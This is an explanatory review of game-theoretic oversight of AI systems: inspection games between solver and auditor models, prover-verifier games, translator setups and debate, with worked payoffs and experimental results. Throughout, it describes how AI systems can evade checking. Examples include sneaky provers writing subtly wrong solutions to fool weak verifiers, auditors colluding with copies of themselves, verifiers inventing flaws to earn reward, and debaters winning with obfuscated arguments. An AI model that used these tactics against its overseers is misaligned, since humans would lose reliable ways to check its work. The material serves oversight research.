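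In the basic version of the model, the solver chooses between aligned and misaligned answers and cannot abstain. It gets *r*_A for an answer that passes and *r*_M for one that the resolution step rejects. A misaligned answer also brings it an extra Ω, which represents whatever ordinary training adds for a persuasive but wrong answer. The auditor gets *r*_catch for a correct flag, loses *r*_fp for a false alarm, and loses *r*_audit whenever it flags. At the mixed equilibrium,

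probability of an aligned answer = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp)

probability of an audit = Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M).

The inspection game is the special case with Ω = 2, *r*_A − *r*_M = 5 + *F*, *r*_catch = *b*, *r*_audit = 1 and no penalty for false alarms. With a bounty of 5, the solver's answers are aligned 80% of the time if false alarms carry no penalty, but 50% if each one reduces the auditor's payoff by 3. The penalty makes the auditor more cautious, which makes the solver less careful even though the solver's own score is the same.

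#### Noisy verdicts

The formulas assume that the resolution step is always right. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a version in which the resolution step makes mistakes and the solver sometimes answers wrongly despite trying to answer well. Suppose 10% of the solver's answers turn out the opposite of what it intended, and the resolution step rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Switching from misaligned to aligned answers then lowers the chance of rejection by only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With no fine, the audit rate needed to keep the solver indifferent rises from 40% to 0.4/0.48, or about 83%.

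If the resolution step rejected 60% of wrong answers instead of 80%, the required audit rate would be 125%, so even constant auditing would not deter the solver. A fine of 5 would lower the required rate to about 63%. When the judge is unreliable, the size of the fine can therefore determine whether deterrence is possible.

Mistakes can also give the auditor a reason to keep auditing. In the example with the more accurate judge, a solver that always tries to answer well still has 26% of its answers rejected, some of them wrongly. An auditor that earns 5 per rejection and loses 1 per audit therefore does best by auditing every answer, and the solver's best response is to keep trying. Neither party randomises any longer at equilibrium, but the designer pays for a resolution step on every answer.

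#### Random review of the auditor

An auditor that never flags anything would hide every mistake. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every flagged answer and a random fraction *ρ* of the unflagged ones. The random draw is made after both machines have acted, so neither can predict which unflagged answers will be reviewed. If the review exposes a mistake the auditor missed, the designer can penalise both machines.

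This restores some of the benefit of commitment, because the designer fixes *ρ* in advance. Suppose the judge is accurate, *ρ* is 5%, and the auditor is always silent. A misaligned answer that gains the solver 2 then has a 5% chance of rejection, so the loss from rejection must exceed 40 to deter it, which means a fine above 35 in the notation of the inspection game. If the auditor flagged every wrong answer, no fine would be needed.

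Random review also lets the designer estimate how often the machines fail. Flagged answers always reach the judge, so they are over-represented among judged answers. The designer corrects for this by counting each reviewed but unflagged answer 1/*ρ* times, which is 20 times here. A smaller *ρ* saves money but makes the estimate less precise.

### Searching for good penalties

The designer has its own value for each outcome, separate from both machines' rewards. The table compares the values that Agarwal and colleagues chose for the designer with their default rewards for the two machines in a coding task.

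| Outcome | Solver's reward | Auditor's reward | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, auditor silent | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Right answer, false alarm | 1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, auditor catches it | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, auditor silent | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |

An auditor that raises a flag but fails to expose the mistake loses 0.15, and one that produces an invalid flag loses 2.

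The designer would most like the solver to give right answers and the auditor not to audit. That is not an equilibrium when misaligned answers bring extra reward, because without audits nothing deters the solver from giving them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training. Because networks adjust gradually, a designer who keeps changing the rewards may be able to hold the networks near a good state that no fixed rewards would sustain.

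Choosing the rewards is an optimisation problem with two levels. The designer picks a set of rewards, the machines train on it for a while, and the designer can measure the value of their behaviour only after that. No formula links the rewards to the result, so the designer has to learn by trial, as in the bandit problem from the assistance games. Here, each option is a complete set of rewards.

The experiment uses a method called Thompson sampling to choose among eight sets of rewards. Besides the default, these include sets that reward abstention more, penalise uncaught mistakes, or give the auditor a larger reward for catching a mistake. For each set, the controller program keeps an average of the values measured after using it, giving less weight to older results because the machines keep changing. It then draws a random score around each average and uses the set with the highest score.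 The scores vary more for sets with few recent trials, so the program keeps trying those sets.

### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open language model for programming. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then saw the program and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail, or abstained. The researchers ran each program against a set of reference tests to check whether it was correct. In each of 80 training rounds, they updated the solver 75 times and then the auditor 75 times under the same rewards.

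The first of three main baselines kept the default rewards throughout, and the second used fixed rewards of 0 or 1. The third trained the solver alone for the same total number of updates, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else. The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program, so abstentions don't count as hallucinations.

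On 200 held-out tasks, the adaptive method lowered this rate from 64% to 41%. The baselines ended between 60% and 63%, so the reduction relative to the best of them was about 32%. The abstract of the revised paper reports a reduction of up to 52%. Each method had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between runs.

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the solver also produced 32% fewer wrong programs than the baseline with 0-or-1 rewards, mainly by abstaining. When the researchers forced it to attempt every problem, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the original model. But it chose well when to abstain, since it failed 99% of the problems it would otherwise have declined. On the held-out tasks, it failed 86% of those it would have declined and 58% overall.

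#### How the auditor stopped auditing

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor had come to abstain 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game effect, in which a more reliable solver leaves the auditor less to find.

That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's programs were still wrong at the end of this run. An auditor that could reliably find the bugs would have earned high rewards by testing them. Under the default rewards, silence is safe and failed attempts are heavily penalized. Suppose the auditor's tests expose 30% of the wrong programs and a tenth of its tests are invalid. The reward for catches then averages 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 per attempt, while the penalty for invalid tests averages 0.2. An auditor this unskilled does better by staying silent, even when most programs are wrong.

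Because the auditor stayed silent, the solver lost nothing by guessing. A wrong program that nobody catches earns it 0.1, the same as abstaining. If the auditor caught every mistake, the solver would do better to abstain whenever its chance of success was below 55%.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Only one of the three baselines ever gives the solver a reason to abstain, and it does so only when an auditor is active. But the adaptive method's pool includes a set of rewards under which an uncaught mistake earns −0.55 and abstaining earns 0.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better rewards rather than from changing them. Training with that set alone would help separate the two explanations.

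The program also made little use of what it learned about the sets. Over 80 rounds, it chose each of the eight sets 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their values were all between 0.26 and 0.28. Rotating through the sets might have worked as well. In a further test, results improved on the main schedule when the rewards changed half as often, with longer training in between, and worsened when they changed twice as often.

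A commenter on Hazan's post suggested a more direct test of whether changing rewards stabilises good behaviour. The researchers could take a well-performing pair, freeze the rewards, and see whether further training makes the pair worse.

Fixed rewards can go wrong. In another run, the solver trained alone and received 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program. It abstained on 97.5% of the held-out tasks and solved 1.5%. It could have earned more by attempting every task, which is the better strategy if over about 11% of the programs are right. Training failed to find that strategy, so a designer can't predict the outcome from the payoffs alone.

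Most of the final improvement came from the solver. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training and measured the designer's average value. With the final solver, that value was 0.18 when the auditor was untrained and 0.21 when it was the final one. With an untrained solver and the final auditor, it was 0.09. The auditor may still have mattered during training by penalising the solver's mistakes.

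### Collusion, cost and the designer's own score

Hazan assumes that the solver and the auditor do not collude, but in the inspection game they often have a reason to. Once the auditor has found a shortcut, its silence is worth 5 + *F* to the solver, while reporting the shortcut earns the auditor the bounty *b*. If they can make side payments, both gain from a bribe whenever *b* is less than 5 + *F*. A larger fine therefore makes bribery more attractive unless the bounty rises with it. In 1974, Becker and George Stigler similarly proposed paying human enforcers enough to make collusion irrational.

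The bounty can also be too large. An honest job that the auditor doesn't check gives the two parties a total of 7. A shortcut that the auditor catches gives them *b* − 1 − *F*, so if *b* is more than 8 + *F*, they do better by staging shortcuts and sharing the bounty. With a fine of 5, the designer has to keep the bounty between 10 and 13 to remove both temptations.

Machines in training can't normally pay each other to collude, but they may not need to if they are copies of the same model. The copies may have the same blind spots, so the auditor would miss exactly the mistakes that the solver makes. In one run, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the auditor with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, and the designer's value was still positive, at 0.17. They note that this doesn't establish that the method resists collusion. Random review would expose some shared mistakes, but only if the judge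 didn't have the same blind spots.

The method depends heavily on the judge in other ways too. In the coding experiment, the reference tests were easy to run and gave clear verdicts on every program, so the experiment did not test random review or a resolution step that is difficult or unreliable. Another objection under Hazan's post is that many alignment methods work well when someone can reliably check the answers. The harder problem is how a system will behave on tasks where nobody can check them, and a reward based on verdicts gives little guidance there.

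Even with tests that needed little computing power, the adaptive run used more than training the solver alone. The researchers allocated about 40 hours of GPU time to training the adaptive run, compared with about 20 hours for the solver alone, and another 20 to evaluation. Matching the number of updates does not remove this difference, because the two-machine version also has to generate and run the auditor's tests.

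Nobody in the model scores the designer. Agarwal and colleagues say the values they assign to outcomes are mainly meant to rank them, but the program that selects the rewards uses the exact numbers. A wrong answer that the auditor catches is worth 0.5 to the designer, and an abstention is worth 0.1. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of mistakes, the designer therefore prefers an answer that is certain to be wrong to an abstention. This may partly explain why the adaptive method had the lowest hallucination rate on LiveCodeBench but not the highest value for the designer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the different mix of problems, which made the solver's habits of abstaining less suitable.

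Tsebelis describes the choice of rules as an earlier stage of the game, in which whoever sets the payoffs works backwards from the behaviour those payoffs will produce. The rules then depend on that party's incentives. For example, a development team whose bonus depended only on the hallucination rate would prefer the solver that abstained on 97.5% of tasks, even though it was almost useless, because its hallucination rate was 1%, far below that of the adaptive method.

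## Provers and verifiers scored for different things

The auditor in the coding experiment had to look for mistakes in whatever the solver wrote, however hard it was to read. In a **prover-verifier game**, the subordinate's score also depends on how its work looks to the controller. The subordinate is a *prover*, a strong model that gives an answer and a justification. The controller is a *verifier*, usually a much weaker model, which judges whether the answer is right. The auditor earned a bounty for catching mistakes, but the verifier's score falls both for rejecting a good answer and for accepting a bad one.

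The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this into a game between neural networks. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover's score rises with the probability that the verifier answers yes, whether or not the plus sign is there. Through training, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier answered no.

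A good proof system has two properties. **Completeness** means that if the right answer is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier of it. **Soundness** means that if the right answer is no, no prover can trick the verifier into saying yes.

### Three roles and their scores

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the game from yes-or-no questions to worked solutions of maths problems. The verifier gives each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1, and does best when it scores correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0. A *helpful* prover does best when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution, and a *sneaky* prover does best when it convinces the verifier with an incorrect one. The same model plays both provers, and its prompt specifies the role.

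For a given problem, let *v*ₕ be the verifier's score for the helpful prover's solution, and let *c*ₕ be 1 if that solution is correct and 0 if it is not. Let *v*ₛ and *c*ₛ be the same for the sneaky prover. The verifier's payoff is

*R*_V = −½ E[*l*(*v*ₕ, *c*ₕ)] − ½ E[*l*(*v*ₛ, *c*ₛ)],

where E is the average over problems and *l* is a penalty that is 0 only if the score matches the truth. The prover's payoff is

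*R*_P = ½ E[*r*(*v*ₕ, *c*ₕ)] + ½ E[*r*(*v*ₛ, 1 − *c*ₛ)].

The second number inside *r* is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 otherwise. The reward *r* must meet two conditions. Under the *role condition*, any solution that fits the role earns more than any that does not, so *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂. Under the *persuasion condition*, if two solutions both fit the role, the more convincing one earns more, so *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂.

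A simple reward that meets both conditions is 1 + *v* for a solution that fits the role and 0 for one that does not. Suppose the prover can choose among four solutions to a problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Correct but muddled | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Obviously wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

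The helpful prover submits the clear solution and the sneaky prover submits the subtle mistake. If the penalty is the squared error, the verifier loses 0.01 on the clear solution and 0.49 on the subtle mistake, so it gains most by learning to recognise that kind of mistake. If a prover's reward were just the verifier's score, without the role condition, the prover would submit any wrong solution that scored above 0.9.

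### From equilibrium to reliable checking

Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the parties are in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. Completeness here means the helpful prover's solution to every problem is correct and scores 1. Soundness means every incorrect solution, from any prover, scores 0. The proof assumes the provers can produce any solution and each problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

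Suppose first that both properties hold. Then no player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover receives *r*(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover receives *r*(0, 1) and cannot do better, because every incorrect solution scores 0 and a correct one would violate the role condition. The verifier makes no mistakes, so its penalty is 0.

Now suppose the parties are in equilibrium. The verifier could have committed to a rule that recognises correct solutions perfectly and has a penalty of 0, so its equilibrium penalty must also be 0. The helpful prover's solutions must all be correct, since otherwise it would gain by switching to a correct one. Because the verifier has no penalty, it must give those solutions a score of 1, which is completeness.

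The proof of soundness depends on the sneaky prover. If some incorrect solution scored 0.3, the persuasion condition would lead the sneaky prover to submit it, or another that scored higher. The verifier would then incur a penalty, which contradicts the previous step. Every incorrect solution must therefore score 0, including those that nobody submits. Without a sneaky prover, the verifier could accept everything and incur no penalty, because the helpful prover is always right, but any dishonest prover could then fool it. Anil and colleagues likewise found that verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

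The verifier can give a correct but muddled solution a low score without penalty, as long as the helpful prover has a clearer correct one to submit. This gives the prover a reason to write solutions in a form that the verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues call this checkability *legibility*.

The proof assumes that the verifier has an error-free rule available, but a weak model may not have one. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

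### Who moves first

Anil and colleagues show that a prover-verifier game works best when the verifier commits first, whereas in the drug example the advisers committed before the doctor chose. They compare all eight possible orders in which the prover and the verifier choose their strategies and learn which problem they face.

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
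|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses before the prover and before seeing the problem (two orders) | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both choose at once, then see the problem | Yes | No | Verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover chooses, then verifier, then they see the problem | No | No | Prover reveals nothing |
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing (four orders) | No | No | Verifier needs no checking rule |

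When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, the verifier may ignore the messages while the prover sends nonsense. This is a Nash equilibrium because the prover has no reason to send evidence that the verifier would ignore, and the verifier has no reason to read nonsense.

In Anil and colleagues' game, a prover that commits first does best by sending uninformative messages. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Suppose yes is the right answer to half the questions. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier always gives yes a probability of 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. If the messages move the verifier to 90% half the time and to 10% the other half, the penalty averages 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody knows what is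 true.

A verifier that commits first can announce that it will say yes only if the prover points to a plus sign. The prover's best strategy is then to point to one whenever it can. But if the verifier has already seen the problem, it can commit to the right answer for that problem alone, and no general method of checking emerges.

### The 2024 experiment

Kirchner and colleagues tested their game at OpenAI on grade-school maths, which is no longer difficult for leading models. The prover and verifier came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. They then froze it and trained the prover against it by reinforcement learning. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so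 only the collection of solutions carried over. Solutions that fooled one verifier became training data for the next, so the sneaky prover had to find new ways to fool it.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. In round 3, it did the arithmetic correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so it got 75 for the father's age.

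#### A reward that broke the theory

The reward that worked best did not meet the role condition. Any solution that scored below its batch's average earned −1, whether or not it fitted the role. A solution that scored above the average earned its margin over the average if it fitted the role and lost that amount if it did not. A helpful prover could therefore lose 0.2 for a wrong solution that scored 0.2 above the average, but lose 1 for a correct solution that scored below it.

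Under a reward closer to the theory, each prover received the verifier's score for every solution that fitted its role and −2 for the rest. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing, and fooling the verifier did not get steadily harder over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistake. Consistent with this, a very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout training, whereas under the more successful reward it could do no better than chance by the last round.

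The size of the verifier also mattered. Training behaved similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with unreadable output. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

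#### Human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without calculators or scratch paper. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as they did with less optimised ones.

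People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well on these as on the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. They also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results.

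#### The legibility tax

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. This loss is called the **legibility tax**. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their own results may overstate it, because their prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier read. They also note that they could have stopped training the correctness-only prover earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible.

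A similar trade-off appears in newer models, though less consistently. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They showed weak models longer and longer portions of each piece and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on this measure. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first, and the overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness to weak models was only −0.39.

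Training with a critic can also raise accuracy. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) describes a reasoner that earns reward for logically consistent steps that lead to correct answers, and a discriminator that earns reward for detecting errors in those steps. On a 2024 competition-maths test, two small models trained this way scored 7.3 and 10 percentage points higher than strong reinforcement-learning baselines. However, the discriminator earns reward for finding errors, not for making the reasoning easy for a weaker reader to check.

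### Scoring a translator for faithfulness

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They train a *solver* only for correctness and then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator's reward depends on faithfulness, meaning that its answer matches the solver's, whether or not that answer is correct. A sneaky translator still earns reward for convincing wrong answers, and it is given the right answer so that it can avoid that answer.

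The difference shows when the solver is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 45 and the solver says 36. With the simple reward used earlier, each party would earn the following:

| Answer in the submitted solution | Helpful prover, older game | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 + *v* | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 0 | 1 + *v* | 1 + *v* |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 1 + *v* |

The faithful translator now has a reason to make the solver's mistake look convincing, so the verifier has to catch mistakes from both translators. Kim and Lee prove that the parties are in a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the protocol is complete and sound, so in equilibrium the verifier does catch them. Completeness here requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions from the translator, so the solver can still be wrong.

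In training, Kim and Lee changed this incentive. When the solver was wrong, a faithful translation that scored above average was penalised by its margin over the average instead of rewarded by it. One that scored below average received a fixed penalty of 2, more than the largest margin possible with four attempts per problem. The reward therefore still favoured defending a wrong answer slightly better than average.

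The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and the translators, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the time, and the untrained model 9.6%.

The translator matched the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly have differed from the solver's. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have been just as accurate. The more important claim, that the translations are easier to check, has weaker evidence. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people,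 and both models were small and already old.

Kim and Lee acknowledge a second possible cause of the older method's low accuracy. Their version of it did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, while the translator started from a finished solution. Letting the older method's prover reason first would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from scoring one text for both correctness and legibility.

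Kirchner and colleagues see another advantage in separating the two texts. Training a model to make its reasoning look convincing may teach it to hide its intentions, whereas using a translator does not change the original reasoning. But the translation shows only that an answer holds up, not how the solver found it.

### More messages, more provers and an adversary

In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that allowing only one message limits what the verifier can check. They also prove that if the parties can use more strategies than Anil and colleagues allowed, an equilibrium need not correspond to a valid proof, nor a valid proof to an equilibrium.

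Their alternative lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds and scores both parties on the worst case instead of the average. A verifier that is right on 99% of programs does well on average even if a prover can always fool it about the remaining 1%. With worst-case scoring, the approximate equilibria led by the verifier are again exactly the valid proof systems.

Worst cases are hard to find in a limited set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore add an adversary that picks one case where the right answer is yes and one where it is no, and gains whatever the verifier loses on them. They prove that the verifier and prover have the same equilibrium strategies in this game as in the worst-case game. It requires an adversary that can produce any possible case, and they did not use one in their experiments.

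They also add a second prover with the same payoff as the first, unlike setups in which two provers argue against each other before a judge. The two can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate while the verifier cross-examines them. A single prover can adjust each answer to fit all the earlier questions, but each of these two has to answer without knowing what the other was asked.

In complexity theory, a single message from the prover lets the verifier check problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once supplied. Several rounds with one prover extend this to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A second prover extends it to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. These results assume provers with unlimited computing power, so they show what a protocol could achieve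 but don't establish what neural networks will learn.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on Python programs after a model had inserted a subtle bug into half of them. GPT-4o served as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, and the multi-round versions with one and two provers improved accuracy most, by about 11%. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. However, the ranking depended on the training method. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer during training, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, and the protocol with two opposed provers did particularly well on the worst cases.

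Two papers from 2026 use fixed protocols with proven limits on error, so the verifier does not have to learn how to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the problem. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the verifier can take the prover back to an earlier point in the exchange. The verifier always accepts an honest prover and accepts a cheating one with probability at most 1/3, however powerful the cheating prover is. Requiring the prover to pass ten independent runs would reduce that probability to below 1 in 59,000. The computation must first be written as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations, which is much more restrictive than allowing a solution in ordinary English.

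### Scoring the verifier's reasons

A verifier that earns reward only for the right verdict can reach it for the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The model's reward depended on how close its grade was to an expert's. If it gave a flawed proof the right grade but justified the grade with an invented flaw, it still got full reward.

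They therefore trained another model to score whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its grades. The same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

Shao and colleagues also changed the prover's score to include how well it assesses its own proof. The proof's grade counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A prover with a fatally flawed proof gets nothing if it calls the proof perfect, but up to 0.24 if it correctly describes the flaw. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. There is no sneaky prover, and the verifier gets harder cases as the honest prover improves. The final system solved five of the six problems from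 the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Letting one party reject work can create a different problem. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a searcher that gathers documents and a generator that answers from them or abstains. The generator earns 1 for a correct answer if the documents are sufficient, or 1 for abstaining if they are not. The searcher earns 1 only if its documents are sufficient and the generator does not abstain.

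Suppose the generator thinks there is a 60% chance that the documents are sufficient, and it can answer correctly half the time when they are. Answering then earns it 0.3 on average and abstaining earns it 0.4, so it abstains, and the searcher earns nothing even if its documents were sufficient. Park and colleagues discourage this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones during training, which gives the generator more practice at answering from imperfect evidence. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, their method averaged 42.3% with one base model and 47.2% with another, compared with 40.3% and 45.6% for the best alternatives.

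Better scoring cannot make up for knowledge the verifier lacks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a prover and a verifier that hold a dialogue without further training, and measures whether the answers the verifier accepts are more accurate than those it rejects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, that difference shrank sharply and the verdicts were little better than chance.

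## Two debaters with opposed payoffs

In **debate**, two AI systems argue before a judge, and the winner's gain is the loser's loss. The judge follows a rule for picking the winner and, unlike the verifier in a prover-verifier game, has no score of its own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Overman and Bayati contrast this passive judge with the human in the Oversight Game, who also chooses a strategy.

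### Why honesty should win

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two debaters, Alice and Bob, each pick one to defend. If they pick the same answer, each gets 0. If they disagree, a judge picks the winner, who gets 1, and the loser gets −1. The judge sides with the true answer 80% of the time, so an honest debater facing a liar averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each cell gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

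| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 0, 0 | 0.6, −0.6 |
| **Alice lies** | −0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

Honesty is the dominant strategy for both debaters. If the truth wins with probability *h*, an honest debater averages 2*h* − 1 against a liar, so honesty is dominant as long as *h* is more than one half. If *h* were 0.4, for example, lying would be dominant.

The premise of debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The usual reason is that a false conclusion needs at least one false step to support it, and the opponent can lead the judge to that step. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value, the writer traces the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library. The judge then only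 has to check which version of the library is installed.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can check only simple claims can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that a judge can settle with a single prover over several rounds. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the guarantee is that the system proposing an answer has a winning strategy if and only if the answer is correct.

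Real debaters and judges may not behave as the game assumes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. This helps honesty only where those beliefs are true, and the experiment used subjective questions with no agreed answer.

### One adviser paid to persuade

In *consultancy*, by contrast, a single adviser gets 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. If the adviser is defending a false answer that the judge would accept 70% of the time, admitting the mistake reduces its expected payoff from 0.7 to 0, and nobody else gains by pointing it out. In a debate, the opponent can raise its own payoff from −1 to 1 by exposing the same mistake.

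*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy. Claude Opus 4.5, with no further training, played the debaters and the adviser and argued for sides assigned in advance. People chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

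Experiments with AI judges gave mixed results. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to about 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a mistaken one. This is some evidence against the premise that truth has the advantage.

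### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can also win with a dishonest argument whose flaw nobody can find. Beth Barnes described this **obfuscated arguments problem** in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters.

In her example, Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test can show that it is not, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. Alice divides the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does, but neither knows which. Bob has to challenge one range, and Alice can divide that range again in the next round.

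Suppose exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and the judge can check whichever one Bob picks. The table shows Alice's average payoff under two rules for an argument Bob fails to refute. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.

| Alice's argument | Unrefuted argument wins | Unrefuted argument loses if it is too long to check |
|---|---|---|
| True, 100 subclaims | 1 | −1 |
| False, with an obvious flaw | −1 | −1 |
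| False, with one hidden flaw | 0.98 | −1 |

Under the first rule, lying reduces Alice's payoff by only 0.02. If the judge rejected more than 1% of true arguments but still rejected every flawed one that Bob caught, lying would give her the higher payoff. The second rule stops the lie but also rejects the true argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that when each side defends its own answer, a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw.

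### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol called **prover-estimator debate** in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

In a debate with one level of splitting, the number *r* is at most 1 and makes the earlier payments smaller than the later ones.

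1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability *p* that it is. A random draw says "true" with probability *p*, and Alice gets *r*² if the draw matches her answer.
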